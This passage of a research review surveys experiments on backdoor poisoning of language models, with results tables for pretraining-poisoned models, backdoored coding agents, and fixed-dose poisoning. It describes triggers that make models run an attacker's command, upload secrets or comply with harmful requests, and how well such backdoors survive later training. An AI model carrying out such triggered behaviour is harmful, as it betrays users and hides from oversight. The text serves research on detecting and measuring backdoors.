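| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
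| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These models learned the rule from documents that stated it in prose. Poisoning with sample conversations worked much less well, never averaging above 4%.

The averages combine runs with very different results. At 1.7 billion weights, the three file-path models ended between 24% and 84%, while the 4-billion models ended between 88% and 97%. Models of every size were trained on the same amount of poison, so the increase with size is easier to interpret than the size effects in fine-tuned sleeper agents, although there were only three runs per size.

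The pretraining column shows why researchers need to measure at every stage. Comparing the 1.7-billion-parameter file-path model before and after all its clean training would suggest that this training made the backdoor about 18 times as effective. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which they tested it. SFT taught the format, and the backdoor became visible. It therefore makes sense to judge persistence from the rate after SFT, but this doesn't show how much of the backdoor SFT itself removed.

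DPO changed the rates very little, but it ran for at most 25 minutes per model, at a learning rate 40 times lower than that of SFT. In the Llama replications, the learning rate strongly affected whether backdoors survived, so a stronger round of DPO might have removed more of the backdoor behavior.

### What the clean models rule out

Hu and colleagues trained one clean model of each size through the same stages as the poisoned models and tested it on all the triggered prompts. None of the three clean models issued the attacker's command at any stage. Each is a matched no-backdoor control because it had the same design, web text, later training and settings as its poisoned counterparts. The match is imperfect because the clean models had probably never seen the rare trigger string. They therefore share one advantage of a starting-model control, which is that they had not learned to ignore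 the trigger.

The clean models had no way to produce the attacker's web address, so testing them cannot rule out that a poisoned model has learned too broad a rule and issues the command whenever someone asks for help setting up a machine. Testing for that requires giving harmless prompts to the poisoned model.

### Putting a neutral identifier in the trigger's place

After each stage of clean training, the team gave the poisoned models 300 ordinary terminal requests, and the models issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of answers. A harder test reused the prompts for the rare-string trigger. Each prompt had a harmless task followed by a short piece of context, such as a chat message or a log excerpt, that contained the trigger. For the control, the team replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

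Testing with the neutral identifier, like testing the small Gemma and Qwen models with harmless tags, is stricter than leaving the trigger out. A model that issued the command whenever a request included a pasted message with an odd code would pass on the bare task but fail with the neutral identifier. After the clean training, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.04% of answers to the bare tasks and at most 0.06% of answers with the neutral identifier.

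The 0.06% control rate is for single answers, so it is not comparable to the 10.5% that the 4-billion-parameter model scored over 32 tries. The highest control rate over 32 tries was 1.0%. The trigger made the command at least ten times as likely over 32 tries and at least 30 times as likely for single answers (1.8% against 0.06%). Because the control rates are so low, the comparison formula gives almost the same result as the raw triggered rate for the 4-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the control could matter for the smallest model, whose triggered rate was only 2.1% over 32 tries.

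The two triggers are harder to compare because they were tested on different kinds of tasks. For the rare string, the team rejected tasks that might set off the command by themselves, such as requests to download or install something. The file-path prompts were setup requests, and one example was a request to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a natural response to that request. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. Replacing "anthropic" with another company's name in the same paths would show how much the setup request contributes.

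### Comparing abilities with the unpoisoned model

The clean models were more useful for measuring whether the backdoor affected ordinary abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, and the difference was under one point at every model size. After all the clean training, the poisoned models chose the correct first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time and the clean model 64.6%. The poisoned models reproduced the whole reference command 11.5% of the time and the clean model 11.9%. With 300 test prompts, a gap of 2.6 points is about one standard error, so there is no sign that the poison helped or harmed performance, and a developer who checked only ordinary abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

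The team lacked the computing power to repeat its tests of smaller doses. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the corpus reduced attack success over 32 tries from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%. The control rate on the same tasks was zero, so both of the lower rates probably reflect a real backdoor, but they are too noisy to show which of the two smaller doses worked better.

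### Backdoored software agents with paired prompts

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started from finished models instead of random weights. They studied a different threat, in which a developer unknowingly adapts a model that someone else has already backdoored. Their three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and about 30 billion weights, worked as agents that fix software. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, which made the agent upload a file of passwords and other secrets to an attacker.

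To insert the backdoor, the team built 2,345 pairs of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent working on a task. The two contexts in each pair were identical except that one contained the trigger. That one led to the malicious command, and the other led to the normal action. The test used 100 new pairs of the same kind. Because the prompts in a pair differed only in the trigger comment, the task could not explain a difference in behaviour.

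The team also divided the tasks into non-overlapping sets for inserting the backdoor, testing it and training the developer's version. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising test tasks, and it keeps the attacker from planting the backdoor on the examples the developer will use. The split may have greatly reduced attack success. In earlier experiments whose sets partly overlapped, attack success after SFT was 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model. With separate sets, it was 20% and 8%.

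The next table shows the backdoor through the developer's training, which began with SFT on successful trajectories and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems. The trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work in the main test and at the first possible point in the second.

| Model | Before the developer's training, random point | After SFT, random point | After RL, random point | After SFT, first point | After RL, first point |
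|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT appears to have had the opposite effect to that in the pretraining study, but the two results are compatible. These models could already follow instructions, so the backdoor was fully visible from the start and SFT could only weaken it. Reinforcement learning then left most of the remaining behaviour in place. The rise from 6% to 12% is six prompts out of 100, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases would happen again.

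None of the 100 prompts without the trigger produced the malicious command at any point checked during reinforcement learning. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the test could not have detected false alarms as rare as those in the pretraining study.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, persistence under further SFT also depends on which clean data the developer uses. Another 3,100 training steps on the same trajectories lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near the end of that run, 3,100 steps on unseen trajectories lowered it to 2%, while a shorter continuation on the old trajectories left it at 16%. The new trajectories also recorded failed attempts instead of successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

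The study uses the unaltered starting model as its clean control for changes in ability. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 software problems in a standard test, but only 20 after the team inserted the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues attribute this drop to the insertion. Comparison with the starting model cannot show whether the malicious half of the training pairs caused the loss or whether training on another agent's trajectories alone would have done the same damage. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from solving none of the problems to 4.3% of them after insertion, and the malicious command is unlikely to be the reason. A matched control trained without the backdoor would separate the two effects.

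### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examines whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a short trigger.

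To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

which is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. The reported score was the perplexity with the trigger minus the perplexity without it, so it already included the trigger-absent arm. A model that wrote gibberish all the time would have scored close to zero.

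An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with an increase above 200, although the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. The models trained on those 100 documents are therefore a partial substitute for a clean control. They still produced normal text after the trigger, even though it had appeared many times in their training data, so the string does not by itself damage the output of every model.

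Poisoning with 250 samples does not work for every backdoor. It produced no successful attacks in any of Hu and colleagues' models, where success required the agent to issue a particular command after further training. When Anthropic announced the 250-sample study, it limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

### Clean references for existing models

To save money in other experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They tested it on prompts with no trigger and on prompts with near-triggers, phrases that resembled the real one. Near-triggers are a stricter control than a neutral identifier because they show how precisely the model has learned the trigger. Poisoning didn't change the model's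 behaviour on prompts with no trigger, but it made the model switch language after some near-triggers. Further clean training soon corrected these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so a test with near-triggers alone would have suggested that clean training was removing the backdoor quickly.

For the ability comparison, the team took a Pythia checkpoint from step 142,000 and trained it for 5 steps on poison, then for 995 on clean text. This brought it to 143,000 steps, the length of the original run, so the published model could serve as a nearly matched control without further training. The two models' scores differed by at most one percentage point on eight benchmarks.

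A fine-tuning experiment on Llama 8B shows what can go wrong without a matched control. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The team compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on 1,000 clean examples and the other on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned.

| Test (100 questions each) | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
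|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless questions that sound harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning, rather than the backdoor, lowered the poisoned model's score on easy science questions. The poisoned model lost 20 points relative to the original model, but the model fine-tuned without poison lost 45. The team thinks part of the damage was a loss of practice at answering with a letter. They suggest that the poisoned model did better because its training data were more varied, which also means that the two fine-tuned models were not perfectly matched.

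One arm of the Llama experiments was close to the shuffled arm that would test whether "data order mostly didn't matter" in the 2024 results. In it, the team mixed the poisoned examples evenly with harmless ones. In another arm, the team put the poisoned examples first, together with examples of refusing harmful requests, and trained on the harmless ones afterwards. The attack worked best with the mixed order. Early poison was mostly ineffective, with attack success close to zero after 100,000 harmless examples. As with the Base64 model, order mattered even though the later examples did not contradict the backdoor. However, the backdoor was probably much weaker than in the Llama replications of the sleeper agents, because the poisoned examples came from at most 2,000 harmful questions, compared with about 235,000 triggered examples in the largest replication runs.

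Souly and colleagues say they did not establish whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a simplified test, they trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. Attack success fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Results were more favourable to the attacker in the earlier *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), where three of four attacks measurably survived later training when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

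### The price of a clean model

Pretraining accounts for nearly all the compute these controls need. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 high-end GPUs, or about 1,730 GPU-hours, and its three later training stages took about 100 GPU-hours in total. A control for poisoned pretraining has to repeat every stage, so it needs far more compute than a control for a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, which only has to repeat training like the later stages.

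The main experiment had 36 poisoned models, covering three sizes, two triggers and two kinds of poison document, with three runs of each combination. All the poisoned models of a given size shared one clean model as their control, so the controls added only about a twelfth to the pretraining compute. A single clean run is enough to show that a clean model does not produce the attacker's command, since each clean model gave tens of thousands of answers without producing it. A single run is weaker evidence for comparing abilities, because two clean runs can also differ by chance.

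The computing needed to pretrain a clean control model rises steeply with size. It is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and Souly and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text. By this estimate, training one clean model with 13 billion weights takes about as much computing as training 470 with 600 million. A company that has just trained its largest model is unlikely to train a second one as a control.

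Branching from a saved checkpoint, as in the Pythia experiments, takes much less compute than separate pretraining runs. Researchers can continue one copy with poison and another without it, so they only need to run the steps after the split. The two copies share everything they learned earlier, which makes the comparison closer than one between separate runs. But this tests only poison that arrives after the split, and a backdoor learned at the start of pretraining would have to persist through much more clean training text.
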